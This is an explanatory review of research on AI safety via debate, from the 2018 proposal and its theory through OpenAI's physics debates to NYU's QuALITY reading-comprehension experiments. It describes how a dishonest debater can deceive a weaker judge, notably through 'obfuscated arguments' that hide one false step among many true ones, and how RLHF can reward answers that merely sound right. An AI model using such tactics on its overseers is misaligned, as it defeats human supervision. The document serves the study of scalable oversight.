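# Independent experiments on AI safety via debate, and whether they were accepted as fair tests

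## What the 2018 debate proposal claimed and how its authors first tested it

AI safety via debate is a proposal for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Two systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, who picks a winner, and training rewards each system for winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then all at OpenAI, set out the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They offered a theorem about idealised debaters, a small experiment with images of digits, and some informal games among colleagues. Other groups began running larger experiments in 2022, first with people arguing and later with language models, and their results range from no effect to a clear benefit for the judge. Making sense of those results requires knowing what the original proposal claimed and also how Irving, Christiano and Amodei thought people should test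 it, because their advice on testing departs from the proposal in places.

### The problem and the game

How people train an AI system depends on what they can check. If someone can do a task, the system can learn by imitating them. If nobody can do it but anyone can recognise success, as with a robot attempting a backflip, the system can learn from people's preferences between its attempts. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It fails when people cannot recognise success, either because a flaw is too subtle or because they do not know the subject. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of later work at OpenAI, compares this to hiring a physicist and paying them according to how good their answers look to a layperson, which encourages lazy and incorrect answers. Researchers call the problem of supervising systems that know or can do more than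 their supervisors "scalable oversight".

Irving and colleagues suggested having a second AI system point out flaws in the first one's answer. The second system may be wrong about a flaw, so the two take turns replying until the dispute comes down to something a person can decide.

In the simplest version, two debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question. Each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to some limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises Alice's chance of winning lowers Bob's by the same amount.

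"AI safety via debate" states as its central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper does not try to prove the claim, and describes whether it holds in a particular setting as an empirical question. Its authors hoped that, if the claim does hold, both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could once the game reached equilibrium, the point at which neither can do better by changing strategy alone. They also hoped that ordinary training methods would find that equilibrium, and that the resulting systems would be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures. A disappointing experiment could therefore mean that lies are easier to tell than to expose, or that the debaters had not learned to play well.

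### Why a short exchange might settle a large question

Irving and colleagues explained the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which is warmer, and the judge leans toward Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns. It does not end when the judge feels certain, because the judge might have felt sure of Bali after Bob's first statement, having forgotten about the passport, and just as sure of Alaska after Alice's reply.

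Alice and Bob leave out some points relevant to the choice, such as the beaches in Bali or the summer weather in Alaska. All the possible points, replies and replies to replies form a huge tree, and the debate follows one path through it. That path is evidence about the whole tree because each debater had every reason to choose the strongest reply available. If a better objection to Bali existed, Alice would have used it. She also cannot switch to Hawaii halfway through, since abandoning Alaska concedes that Bob had beaten it. "AI safety via debate" compares this to the board game Go. An amateur cannot evaluate a professional's moves, but can count the score at the end of a game between two professionals and conclude that the winner is probably the better player. The reasoning depends on both debaters being good enough to find the strongest reply, and this requirement caused problems in OpenAI's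 later experiments with people.

The paper's theorem puts the same idea in terms of computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, H can answer the questions in a class called P. If an AI system supplies a proposed solution x and H only has to check it, the reach grows to the class NP, the questions for which some x exists that makes H(q, x) come out true. In a debate of two statements, Alice must find an x that survives every possible reply y from Bob:

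∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play gives the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory and no limit on time.

Suppose, for example, that Alice claims to know exactly how many primes there are below about a billion. The judge could never count them. But Alice must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong too, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and after about thirty rounds they are arguing over a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction along the way and test whether that number is prime. Bob therefore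 has a way to win exactly when Alice's total is wrong.

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly, and a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues called the complexity results "analogies only" and asked for richer models. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) still states the result for unbounded debaters and a polynomial-time judge. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), Lechner, Pathak and colleagues objected that the theorem ignores learning altogether, and that training may never find a winning strategy for the honest side even if one exists. They also doubted that real AI systems will solve the hardest problems in PSPACE, and thought the systems' advantage over people would more likely come from having learned facts that people have not.

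Lechner and colleagues used their own model, in which the debaters do not know the judge's rule in advance and must learn it from verdicts. They proved that in some cases opposed debaters cannot learn the right answers at all, while cooperating debaters can do so after a fixed number of mistakes. They also found problems that a learner can master with d mistakes if the judge is perfect, but on which k wrong verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to d times k. So a small rate of judging errors can produce a much larger rate of wrong answers. These results do not refute the 2018 theorem, which is about what perfect players could establish before a perfect judge. They do mean that the theorem cannot be used to predict how accurate a real judge will be after reading a real debate, so an experiment that measures this accuracy cannot confirm or refute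 the theorem.

### What the proposal specifies

Later experiments kept some parts of the 2018 design and changed others. These are the parts that matter for comparing them:

- Debaters choose their own answers. Irving and colleagues stressed that the game forces nobody to lie and rewards nobody specifically for fooling the judge. Both debaters can defend the same answer.
- They learn by self-play, which means that a model improves by competing against copies of itself. This also keeps the sides even. If Alice were much stronger than Bob, she might tell lies that he could not refute.
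- An exchange runs until one side has no useful reply left, within a limit on its length.
- One exposed flaw is enough to lose. In competitive human debating, by contrast, a team loses credit for leaving any of its opponents' arguments unanswered. The authors expected some judges to find their rule unnatural, and to go on believing a debater's one moving argument after the opponent had shown another to be misleading.
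- The judge is a human being who is weaker than the debaters, and the authors worried that such a judge might just believe whatever he or she already believed.
- Debaters cannot fake the evidence they reveal. They may show the judge a small piece of a large document or image, and the judge can rely on that piece being genuine. Without this, two debaters could argue forever about a coin toss that the judge never sees.
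- Debate supplies a training signal. Once training is over, the system can just answer the question, and nobody has to hold a debate. Because human time is expensive, the authors also expected a model that imitates the judge to decide most of the training debates.

An experimenter who shows debates to a judge and measures the judge's accuracy is checking whether the reward would point towards the truth, but not whether a system trained on that reward would become honest.

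### The authors' own tests

In 2018 language models could not sustain an argument, so the authors first tested debate on images. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels and 48.2% of the time when given four.

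Both players saw the whole image. Each began by declaring a digit, one true and the other false, and they then took turns revealing pixels to the judge. Neither could alter a pixel, but each could pick the ones that suited its case. The judge then chose whichever declared digit fitted the revealed pixels better. The honest player won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The judge had to choose between only two digits rather than ten, but the authors tried all nine possible lies for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them worked.

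In another version, where the liar did not declare a digit in advance and won if the judge named any wrong digit, the honest player's win rate fell sharply, to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Irving and colleagues connected this to the theory, in which a debater who has to state a position at the outset leaves the opponent fewer arguments to cover. In most of the successful lies, the liar claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The researchers attributed this to their rule that players could reveal only non-black pixels, since an honest player could otherwise have ruled out an 8 by showing black where an 8 would be white.

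This experiment is a limited test of debate because no debater learned anything. A search program with full access to the judge chose the moves, trying 10,000 continuations for each one, so the experiment approximates perfect play and does not show whether training would achieve it. The experiment also compared debate only with random pixels. A comparison with a single player of unknown honesty choosing all six pixels would have been more informative, but the paper did not include one.

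The digit game involved no language, so another experiment used human debaters and a human judge. The two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge could not see. They could say anything they liked and draw rectangles on a blank canvas to mark locations, but each could reveal only one real pixel per debate. Alice might say, truthfully, that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says that it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to keep inventing explanations until the two disagree about a particular pixel, which Alice then reveals. The one-pixel limit hurts the honest side less than it seems to, because a debater who leaves a false claim about a pixel unchallenged has in effect admitted that it is true.

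Irving and colleagues wrote that lying was extremely difficult once the players knew the game, and that the honest player usually won. They published no counts and left formal experiments for later. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *AI safety via debate* (2018), adds that the players usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information. They did this to be fair to the liar, because people find it hard to construct a detailed lie quickly. An AI system might not have that difficulty.

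### Assigned sides and a judge who knows less

Both games deliberately depart from the proposal, and the authors recommended that other experimenters make the same changes. The proposal lets debaters choose what to defend, but in the games the experimenter assigns one to be honest and the other to lie. This is partly for a practical reason, since human players may tell the truth out of habit and two truthful players would test very little. The authors also argued that the change does no harm. If an honest debater beats any liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and a system that learned to play perfectly would be honest even when free to lie. That argument requires the honest debater to beat every possible liar. A search program can try all nine false digits, but researchers who work with people can test only the liars they can recruit.

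Debate is meant for supervising systems that are better than people at some task, but in 2018 most systems were worse, so the authors also needed a substitute for superior ability. They let the debaters see something that the judge could not, which they described as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". Most later experimenters used a hidden text, a passage that the debaters can read but the judge cannot, except for short quotations that the debaters can show.

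A hidden text gives the debaters an advantage in knowledge, which would disappear if the judge saw enough of the text. A capability gap is a difference in reasoning ability, so a less capable judge can read every step of an argument and still fail to follow it. Researchers can create such a gap by using a weaker language model as the judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that the weaker model may reason about arguments so poorly that its verdicts are mostly noise, and that the gap between two models may not resemble the one between people and a superhuman system.

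Experimenters also need something to compare debate with. One option is a judge who answers without help. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used a more demanding comparison called consultancy, in which a single expert argues to the judge for an assigned answer that is correct half of the time, and no second expert objects. They intended it as a worst case of RLHF. A system that learns from human approval may learn to sound right whether or not it is, and a consultant assigned the wrong answer does this deliberately. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that a real system trained with RLHF might be right more than half of the time, so beating consultancy means beating a deliberately pessimistic version of RLHF.

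### Physics debates between people

The first sustained attempt to make debate work in natural language also came from OpenAI. In the second half of 2019, a team that included Elizabeth (Beth) Barnes, Christiano and Irving ran debates between people on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful understanding but little mathematics. One puzzle is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team, which published its account in 2020, aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

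The team had also tried questions about a text the judge could see only in limited quotations. Barnes and colleagues preferred physics partly because it makes the judge deal with unfamiliar and confusing concepts, which they thought any workable method would have to handle. In this respect, their debates were a harder test than those in most later hidden-text studies.

The team originally planned to have debaters write statements of up to 350 characters and online workers judge the transcripts. It would then compare the workers' accuracy with that of people who had read nothing and of people who had read a single explanation of either a right or a wrong answer, a setup close to consultancy. But the online workers rushed, so the team brought in very smart and motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the task. The debates still did not work reliably, and the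 team stopped trying to measure averages and began looking for the causes of failure.

One problem was evasion. The dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject, and judges lost track of which objections still stood. This made it hard for the honest debater to steer the argument to the weak spot in a false case, which in theory is always possible. So the team structured the debates. Each debater set out a few supporting claims, the other raised objections, and the next round dealt with only one disputed objection. The judge then decided the whole debate on the narrow question left at the end.

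Narrow questions made ambiguity more useful to a dishonest debater. In a debate about a floating iceberg with air inside it, one debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and water therefore spills over the edge of the tub. "The iceberg" can mean the ice and the air, whose displacement does not increase, or only the ice, whose displacement does. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack. The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, before the opponent knew which part of the argument would be attacked. The dishonest debater then has to settle on one meaning or give contradictory answers. Software can save such copies, but human players could only imitate the procedure by replaying part of the debate or working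 in pairs. In the idealised theory, cross-examination widens the class of problems debate can resolve from PSPACE to NEXP. Barnes and colleagues wrote that it also seemed to help in practice, but reported no success rates.

### Obfuscated arguments

The team left one problem unsolved. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither debater can locate. They called this an obfuscated argument. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, and therefore that some step must be wrong, but cannot say which. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explains that a debater normally loses by failing to identify a flaw in the other side's argument, so obfuscation allows a dishonest debater to force a draw.

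Barnes had run into an example of this while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She was confident that, without friction, both squirt equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong, but she could not find the mistake.

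Formal logic gives a debater a general way to hide a falsehood. To defend a false claim F, she picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is false, the first assertion is false, and if A is true, the second is. Nobody who is unsure about A can tell which. She can then split each assertion in the same way, using new statements. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions and only one is false, so an opponent who challenges one at random will almost always pick a true one.

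Barnes and Christiano also gave an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is the product of two large primes that are extremely hard to find. The honest debater shows that it is not prime by using a mathematical test and proving the test correct. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which could also factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise say that some step in the honest proof is wrong but that she cannot tell which. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to work, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than checking the proof. The physics arguments worried them more, because there the honest argument was also long and had many steps. They had written out less than half of one honest argument, and it already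 had about thirty parts. A judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the smallest claims.

This removes much of what the PSPACE theorem had seemed to offer. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited ability, one can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have the computing power to verify. The reach of debate shrinks from PSPACE to MA, a much more modest class that covers roughly the cases where a debater could have written out the whole argument for checking. They thought experts are justifiably confident about many more things than they could prove to a layperson step by step, because so much of what experts know comes from experience.

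Barnes and Christiano's evidence consists of arguments that they and their colleagues constructed. As far as they could tell, they could build one for every physics question they had been studying, but they did not measure how often such arguments defeat an honest debater before a judge. When a reader asked under the post whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was "Not systematically". The finding still counted against debate, and it came from people who had helped to invent the method and wanted it to work. The later hidden-text studies mostly avoid the problem, since both debaters can read the whole of a short story and look up any disputed passage. Barnes and Christiano had no remedy in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes the main one offered since, a changed set of rules that works only under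 certain stability assumptions.

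## New York University, 2022: one and two rounds of written argument

Samuel Bowman's group at New York University ran the first of the larger experiments. In two studies published in 2022, hired writers argued for rival answers to questions about short stories, and other people tried to pick the right answer without enough time to read the stories properly. The arguments did not help them in either study.

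*A Small Negative Result on Debate* (2022), Bowman's post about the first study, says his group was working towards a sandwiching experiment. Nobody can directly check whether a method lets people supervise a system that knows more than they do, because nobody would know the right answers. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the usual way round this, which is to give the method to non-experts and see whether it brings them up to the level of experts. Cotra had proposed the idea in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* still called it untested in November 2022. In Bowman's version, expertise meant only reading time, and someone who had spent about twenty minutes on a story counted as an expert on it.

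### The QuALITY questions

The stories and questions came from QuALITY, a dataset that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had built at the same university. It has 381 texts, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words from the free online library Project Gutenberg. Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, to read each text in full and write questions with four possible answers.

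Two sets of annotators then answered the questions. One set read the whole text without a time limit. The other set read the question first, had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and then had five seconds to answer. Pang and colleagues classed a question as hard if most of the hurried annotators got it wrong, and they paid writers a bonus for such questions. About half of the 6,737 questions qualified as hard. When new annotators read a sample of the texts without a time limit, their majority answer was right on 93.5% of all questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. Debate would succeed here if it brought a hurried reader's accuracy close to those figures.

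A "hard" question in this dataset is one whose answer is hard to find in under a minute, which is different from being hard to understand. Annotators who had read the full text said only about a quarter of the time that a hard question needed a third or more of it. When other researchers reused 202 of the questions in a later benchmark, *L-Eval* (2023), they corrected or deleted some faulty ones and found that most QuALITY questions could be answered from a few extracted paragraphs. A judge who sees the right paragraphs may therefore have little need for an argument.

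### One round: what the judges saw

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, cut each question down to two answers, the correct one and a wrong one. The wrong answer had either fooled at least three of the five hurried annotators or struck most of the careful readers as the best decoy. The researchers hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for an assigned answer. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three quotations from the story, called snippets, of up to 250 characters each.

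The researchers did not tell the writers whether their answer was right, though someone who had read the story could usually work it out. Each time a judge chose a writer's answer, the writer earned 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, because a wrong answer is harder to defend.

The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. OpenAI's team had found in its physics debates that online workers rushed. To guard against this, Parrish and colleagues admitted only people who scored above 90% on a reading test, paid them mainly through bonuses for correct answers, and included trials where the answer should have been obvious to anyone making an effort. The median worker got 88.9% of those trials right.

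Judges could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked. Starting a 90-second timer then revealed the entire story alone in one condition, the story and both sides' snippets in another, and the story, snippets and arguments in the third. Clicking on a snippet took the judge to its place in the text. Three workers judged each question in each condition, and no worker saw the same question in two conditions. Unlike in the later studies, the story was not hidden from the judges, but they did not have time to read all of it.

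One question was about a story in which people are trapped on an alien ship, and asked for the ship's main concern. The correct answer was to deliver the passengers unharmed to its master, and the wrong answer was to deliver them unharmed to the bounty hunters pursuing them.

The writer defending the correct answer pointed out that the ship's machine says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The machine also admits that it will have failed if they arrive dead, and it agrees to return to the Moon once a passenger named Kane threatens to kill everyone. The writer added that bounty hunters never appear in the story, and supported the argument with three snippets. The writer defending the wrong answer noted that the machine speaks of "masters" in the plural, and argued that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters. This writer had two snippets, one from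 the same line of dialogue that the opponent had used.

Given a few minutes, most readers would see that the second argument is guesswork. A judge could also search the story for the word "bounty". But judges had 90 seconds for two arguments, five quotations and a whole story, so they had to decide quickly what to check.

### One round: what happened

Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the story and snippets. Adding the arguments did not improve on the snippets. Parrish and colleagues broke down the percentage of correct answers according to which annotators had singled out the wrong option in the original QuALITY tests:

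| Who had singled out the wrong answer | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and careful readers | 68.0 | 73.3 | 71.7 |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2 | 74.0 | 71.2 |
| Careful readers only | 62.5 | 72.3 | 67.7 |

In each row, the snippets raised accuracy by about four to ten percentage points, and accuracy was then about two to five points lower with the arguments. Parrish and colleagues claimed only that the arguments had no clear effect, not that they did harm.

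This comparison is harder on debate than it may look, because people arguing for opposite answers had picked the snippets, and the 2018 proposal lets a debater show the judge a small piece of genuine evidence. Judges who had both snippets and arguments did one to five points better than judges who had only the story, but the prose around the quotations added nothing.

One reason may be that judges took only slightly longer when they also had arguments to read, with a median of 57 seconds compared with 54 seconds for snippets alone. Two arguments of the full permitted length total roughly 170 words, which take most people more than half a minute to read. So judges either skimmed the arguments or read them in time they would otherwise have given to the evidence.

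Of 91 judges who answered a follow-up survey, 51 reported using the arguments, while 21 had ignored them from the start or stopped using them after finding them too misleading. Judges who said they read the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who did not, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. Judges also slightly favored longer arguments, choosing an answer about 1.2 percentage points more often for every ten extra words in its argument, although arguments for right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length.

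Parrish and colleagues conceded that the time limit made the task artificial, but doubted that a slightly longer one would have changed the result. In earlier trials with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, accuracy hardly changed, though they acknowledged that even two minutes might be too short. They thought it mattered more that neither writer had responded to the other, so nobody had told the judge what was wrong with the misleading argument. Irving and colleagues' case for trusting a short exchange depends on the debaters replying to each other. Parrish and colleagues thought a debate with several turns might be needed, and said their study was not strong evidence against debate in general.

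### Adding a rebuttal

Later that year they tested this explanation in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They reused the existing arguments and hired professional writers to rebut them. Each writer saw the story, both answers and both arguments, then wrote a counter-argument to one of the arguments, adding more snippets if these would help. Writers now earned 20 cents for persuading a judge of a correct answer and 75 cents for persuading a judge of a wrong one.

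For the alien ship, the writer arguing for the bounty hunters called the opposing argument deceptive because it left out the ill intent of the ship's masters. This writer claimed that the masters had set a trap for these particular humans and were probably bounty hunters "from context clues", and included the phrase "like rabbits in a snare" among the new snippets. The other writer repeated that the story contains no bounty hunters, and quoted the machine's statement that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you". That quote is close to decisive, since the machine is telling the humans what its masters want. But the debate ended there, so the dishonest side never had to respond to the quote, and the judge could not ask it to.

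The researchers also replaced the judges. They recruited 32 freelancers, favouring people who had worked as teachers, writers or lawyers, and kept the 16 who performed best in a pilot. For each question, the judge made one decision after the opening arguments and another after the counter-arguments, with up to five minutes for each and access to the story throughout. In the comparison condition, judges saw the snippets from both rounds but none of the arguments. The researchers did not test judges with the story alone, because the earlier study had shown that snippets help.

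Judges used a seven-position slider that ran from complete confidence in one answer to complete confidence in the other, with abstention in the middle. Parrish and colleagues wanted to know whether arguments might at least help people recognise when they did not know the answer. Under the first pay scheme, abstaining earned 15 cents, while complete confidence earned 60 cents if right and lost 60 cents if wrong, so judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 60% sure. The judges were more confident than the researchers had expected, and some said in a survey that they disliked looking indecisive. The researchers then raised the payment for abstaining and lowered the reward for confidence, so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure.

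The results, in percentages of all judgments, were as follows:

| Pay scheme and decision | Right, no arguments | Wrong, no arguments | Abstained, no arguments | Right, with arguments | Wrong, with arguments | Abstained, with arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% scheme, first decision | 74.8 | 17.1 | 8.0 | 72.8 | 20.4 | 6.8 |
| 60% scheme, second decision | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 |
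| 75% scheme, first decision | 63.3 | 13.7 | 23.0 | 60.6 | 13.3 | 26.1 |
| 75% scheme, second decision | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 |

Parrish and colleagues found no significant effect of the arguments, the second round or the pay scheme when they left out abstentions. Under the 60% scheme, judges given arguments were right slightly less often and wrong slightly more often. Under the 75% scheme, the difference almost disappeared, and judges who answered at the first decision were right about 82% of the time with or without arguments.

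The rebuttals had little visible effect either. Under the 60% scheme, accuracy went from 72.8% before them to 72.2% after. Under the 75% scheme, it rose by about four points, but it also rose by more than three points among judges who saw no arguments, so the extra time and snippets probably account for most of the gain.

Poorly written arguments do not seem to explain the result. The researchers read four of the stories and scored every argument about them from 1 to 10, based on whether they could think of a better one. Average scores ranged from 7.1 for rebuttals defending wrong answers to 7.9 for rebuttals defending right ones. Between 85% and 90% of the rebuttals clearly responded to the opposing argument.

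The questions may have been part of the problem. On some, one answer was plainly true and the other false, which put the writer defending the false one at a strong disadvantage. Others asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and the researchers thought both answers to these could be defended to some extent, though one was better or more complete. One question from the single-turn study seems to be of this second kind. It asks what showed the humility of a space pilot called Si. The correct answer is that he did not realise people in a fashionable bar would treat him as a celebrity, and the answer marked wrong is his behaviour at a banquet where his employers gave him a gold watch. The writer defending the gold watch argued that Si cares nothing for status symbols and wants only enough money to live on, which is a reasonable description of a humble man. When a judge sides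 with that writer, the dataset records a win for the false answer, even though that answer is partly defensible.

Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate is not a helpful format for questions of this kind, and might harm accuracy when judges have little reason to abstain. They left open that it could help elsewhere, for example on highly technical tasks. The difference in accuracy was not significant, so the data do not establish harm. With only 16 judges, the study could also have missed a modest benefit. The judges had up to ten minutes, over two decisions, with a story that takes about twenty minutes to read, and without any arguments they gave more than four right answers for every wrong one. The arguments therefore had less to add than they would for a judge who could not see the story.

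### The discussion under Bowman's post

Bowman announced the single-turn result on 12 April 2022 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people intend. He said his group would not usually have written up a project so early, but some of its members had constraints that made it worthwhile. He took the result as "a very slight update" towards thinking that debate is hard to use in practice. He added that the update was so slight that it should probably not change anyone's view of debate unless they cared about this exact, constrained application.

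He also explained that the group used human writers because language models of the time handled long texts badly, and skilled, well-paid people gave a better indication of whether the approach could work at all. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* (2024) describes an unnamed 2022 study in which language models supplied arguments for a difficult multiple-choice test, and reading them did not improve people's scores. The description fits the work by Parrish and colleagues, except that people wrote all of its arguments. The mistake makes the result look like a failure of weak models, an explanation the group had chosen human writers to rule out.

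Barnes replied with some debates about a short story from her own earlier experiments, probably among the text-based trials that OpenAI's team had run before it settled on physics. Her group had concluded that debate would not work robustly on such questions, mostly because of how people read. When the dispute is over whether a passage implies something it does not state, human debaters often cannot say why they believe it does, so an honest debater can be right but unable to show it. The belief comes partly from general expectations about what a text is likely to mean, which debate cannot really justify, and partly from small cues in style and word choice that readers may not be able to identify.

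Barnes described another difficulty, which arises when no single quotation settles a question but many each slightly favour one answer. The honest debater then has to claim something like "ten quotations weakly support this answer, and they are independent of one another", and must estimate the strength of each quotation well enough to defend that claim. But she guessed that neither problem explained the new result, and that one round did not give the debate enough depth.

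Bowman answered that his group was "pretty resigned" to debate failing in at least some cases that matter. They wanted to know whether there were large families of questions on which it would often reach a conclusion, and whether it would "fail gracefully", meaning that every debate would end in either the right answer or a draw. The slider in the two-turn study later gave some evidence on graceful failure, if an abstention counts as a draw. The arguments did not reliably turn mistakes into abstentions. Judges who read them made slightly more mistakes and abstained slightly less under the 60% scheme, but made slightly fewer mistakes and abstained slightly more under the 75% scheme.

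Christiano was more enthusiastic about the experiment than Bowman had been. He thought debate research badly needed tasks that simple versions of the method could not handle, and QuALITY looked like one. Its questions seemed to produce clearer failures than the texts Barnes had used, and the language models of the day could almost handle them. He regretted that people did not normally publish early or negative results. He had seen only the sample questions in the paper, but he strongly suspected that debates with several turns could handle them. If they could not, he wrote, it would be "a pretty significant update about debate / the nature of human reasoning / etc."

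He cautioned that the debates might have to become quite complicated, and that some other method might be easier to get working. Even so, before the experiment, one of the inventors of debate had said publicly what result would count against it.

Another reader asked where a single round might be expected to succeed. Bowman had no particular reason for optimism, but suggested fairly simple questions for which a writer could set out the complete argument and any flaw would be obvious. He thought one round requires an extremely careful judge, and several rounds should be more forgiving, especially if the judge can influence where the debate goes. Someone else asked whether a question with good arguments on both sides was just a bad question. Bowman replied that one of the arguments was usually quite misleading, and that people with no time limit and no arguments got about 90% of the questions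 right. This is a fair defence of most of the dataset, though his own group found the debatable questions about mood and character when they read the stories later that year.

After the two-turn study, Bowman added a note saying that the follow-up had also been negative. The group was "still broadly optimistic about debate, but not on this task", and not with such limited time and discussion. It planned to try a wider range of settings and quickly drop the unpromising ones.

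The follow-up did not clearly test Christiano's prediction. He had not said how many turns he had in mind, and he had allowed for complicated debates. Two rounds written by separate people, with no answer to the rebuttals and no questions from the judge, go only slightly beyond the single round he was commenting on. Bowman's group returned to QuALITY and reported in 2023 that longer debates between trained human debaters improved judges' accuracy on these questions.

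## New York University, 2023: full debates between trained human debaters

In the 2022 studies, judges could search the story themselves, and each debater had at most one chance to reply. Michael and colleagues, working in the same group, kept the story from judges and let each debate run for as many rounds as the judge wanted. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates but only 74% of consultancies, in which a single expert argued for an assigned answer. This was the group's first positive result, and readers soon disagreed about whether the difference was large enough to mean much.

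### How the debates ran

Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's competitive debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. They debated from February to August 2023. Judges earned an hourly wage regardless of their results, but leaderboards ranked everyone separately as a judge, an honest debater and a dishonest debater.

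The questions again came from QuALITY, with one right and one wrong answer. Michael and colleagues used only hard questions that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly. They excluded questions that readers had marked as needing only a sentence or two of context, because a debater might settle one of those with a single quotation. The judges had almost no information beforehand, and in 91% of debates they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

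The debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's, and then took turns. Each turn was limited to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software highlighted as genuine. The average story had about 27,700 characters, so a round could reveal at most 1.8% of it. After each round, the judge could ask questions, stated a probability for each answer, and chose whether to continue. The software showed the judge both speeches together, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay could have given them away.

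The team gave judges this active role after trying debates without it. In the earlier debates, debaters could not tell whether they had refuted a point to the judge's satisfaction, so they argued it again. Nobody corrected the judges' basic misunderstandings. Honest debaters also agreed to stop too soon because they overestimated how convincing their case was to someone who had not read the story.

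Judges earned a score for each debate:

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge assigned to the correct answer at the end, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is zero. Judges maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe, and the penalty for continuing gives them a reason to stop once they are unlikely to learn much from another round. Without the penalty, debaters could eventually reveal the whole story. Debaters also earned the logarithm of the probability the judge assigned to their own answer, but with no penalty for length, so a losing debater had no reason to lose quickly.

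One of the debates that Michael and colleagues published as illustrations was about a spy story, "The Cool War". The question was why a Russian agent, Pashkov, sold small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer was that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the wrong one was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The honest debater quoted a report that the police had found two Cuban agents with a store of weapons, who blamed "a fat little Russian" for framing them.

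After these openings, the judge put 70% on the wrong answer, having overlooked the weapons in the honest debater's quotation. After a second round, the judge put 60% on the right answer. The honest debater then quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice for ammunition in a stolen car. The judge noticed that this evidence came later in the story than the opponent's and that the opponent had not disputed it, and finished with 99% on the right answer. The judge had continued twice, so the score was log₂(0.99) − 0.10, or about −0.11. Stopping after the openings, with 30% on the right answer, would have scored −1.74. In a consultancy on the same question, the judge got the answer wrong.

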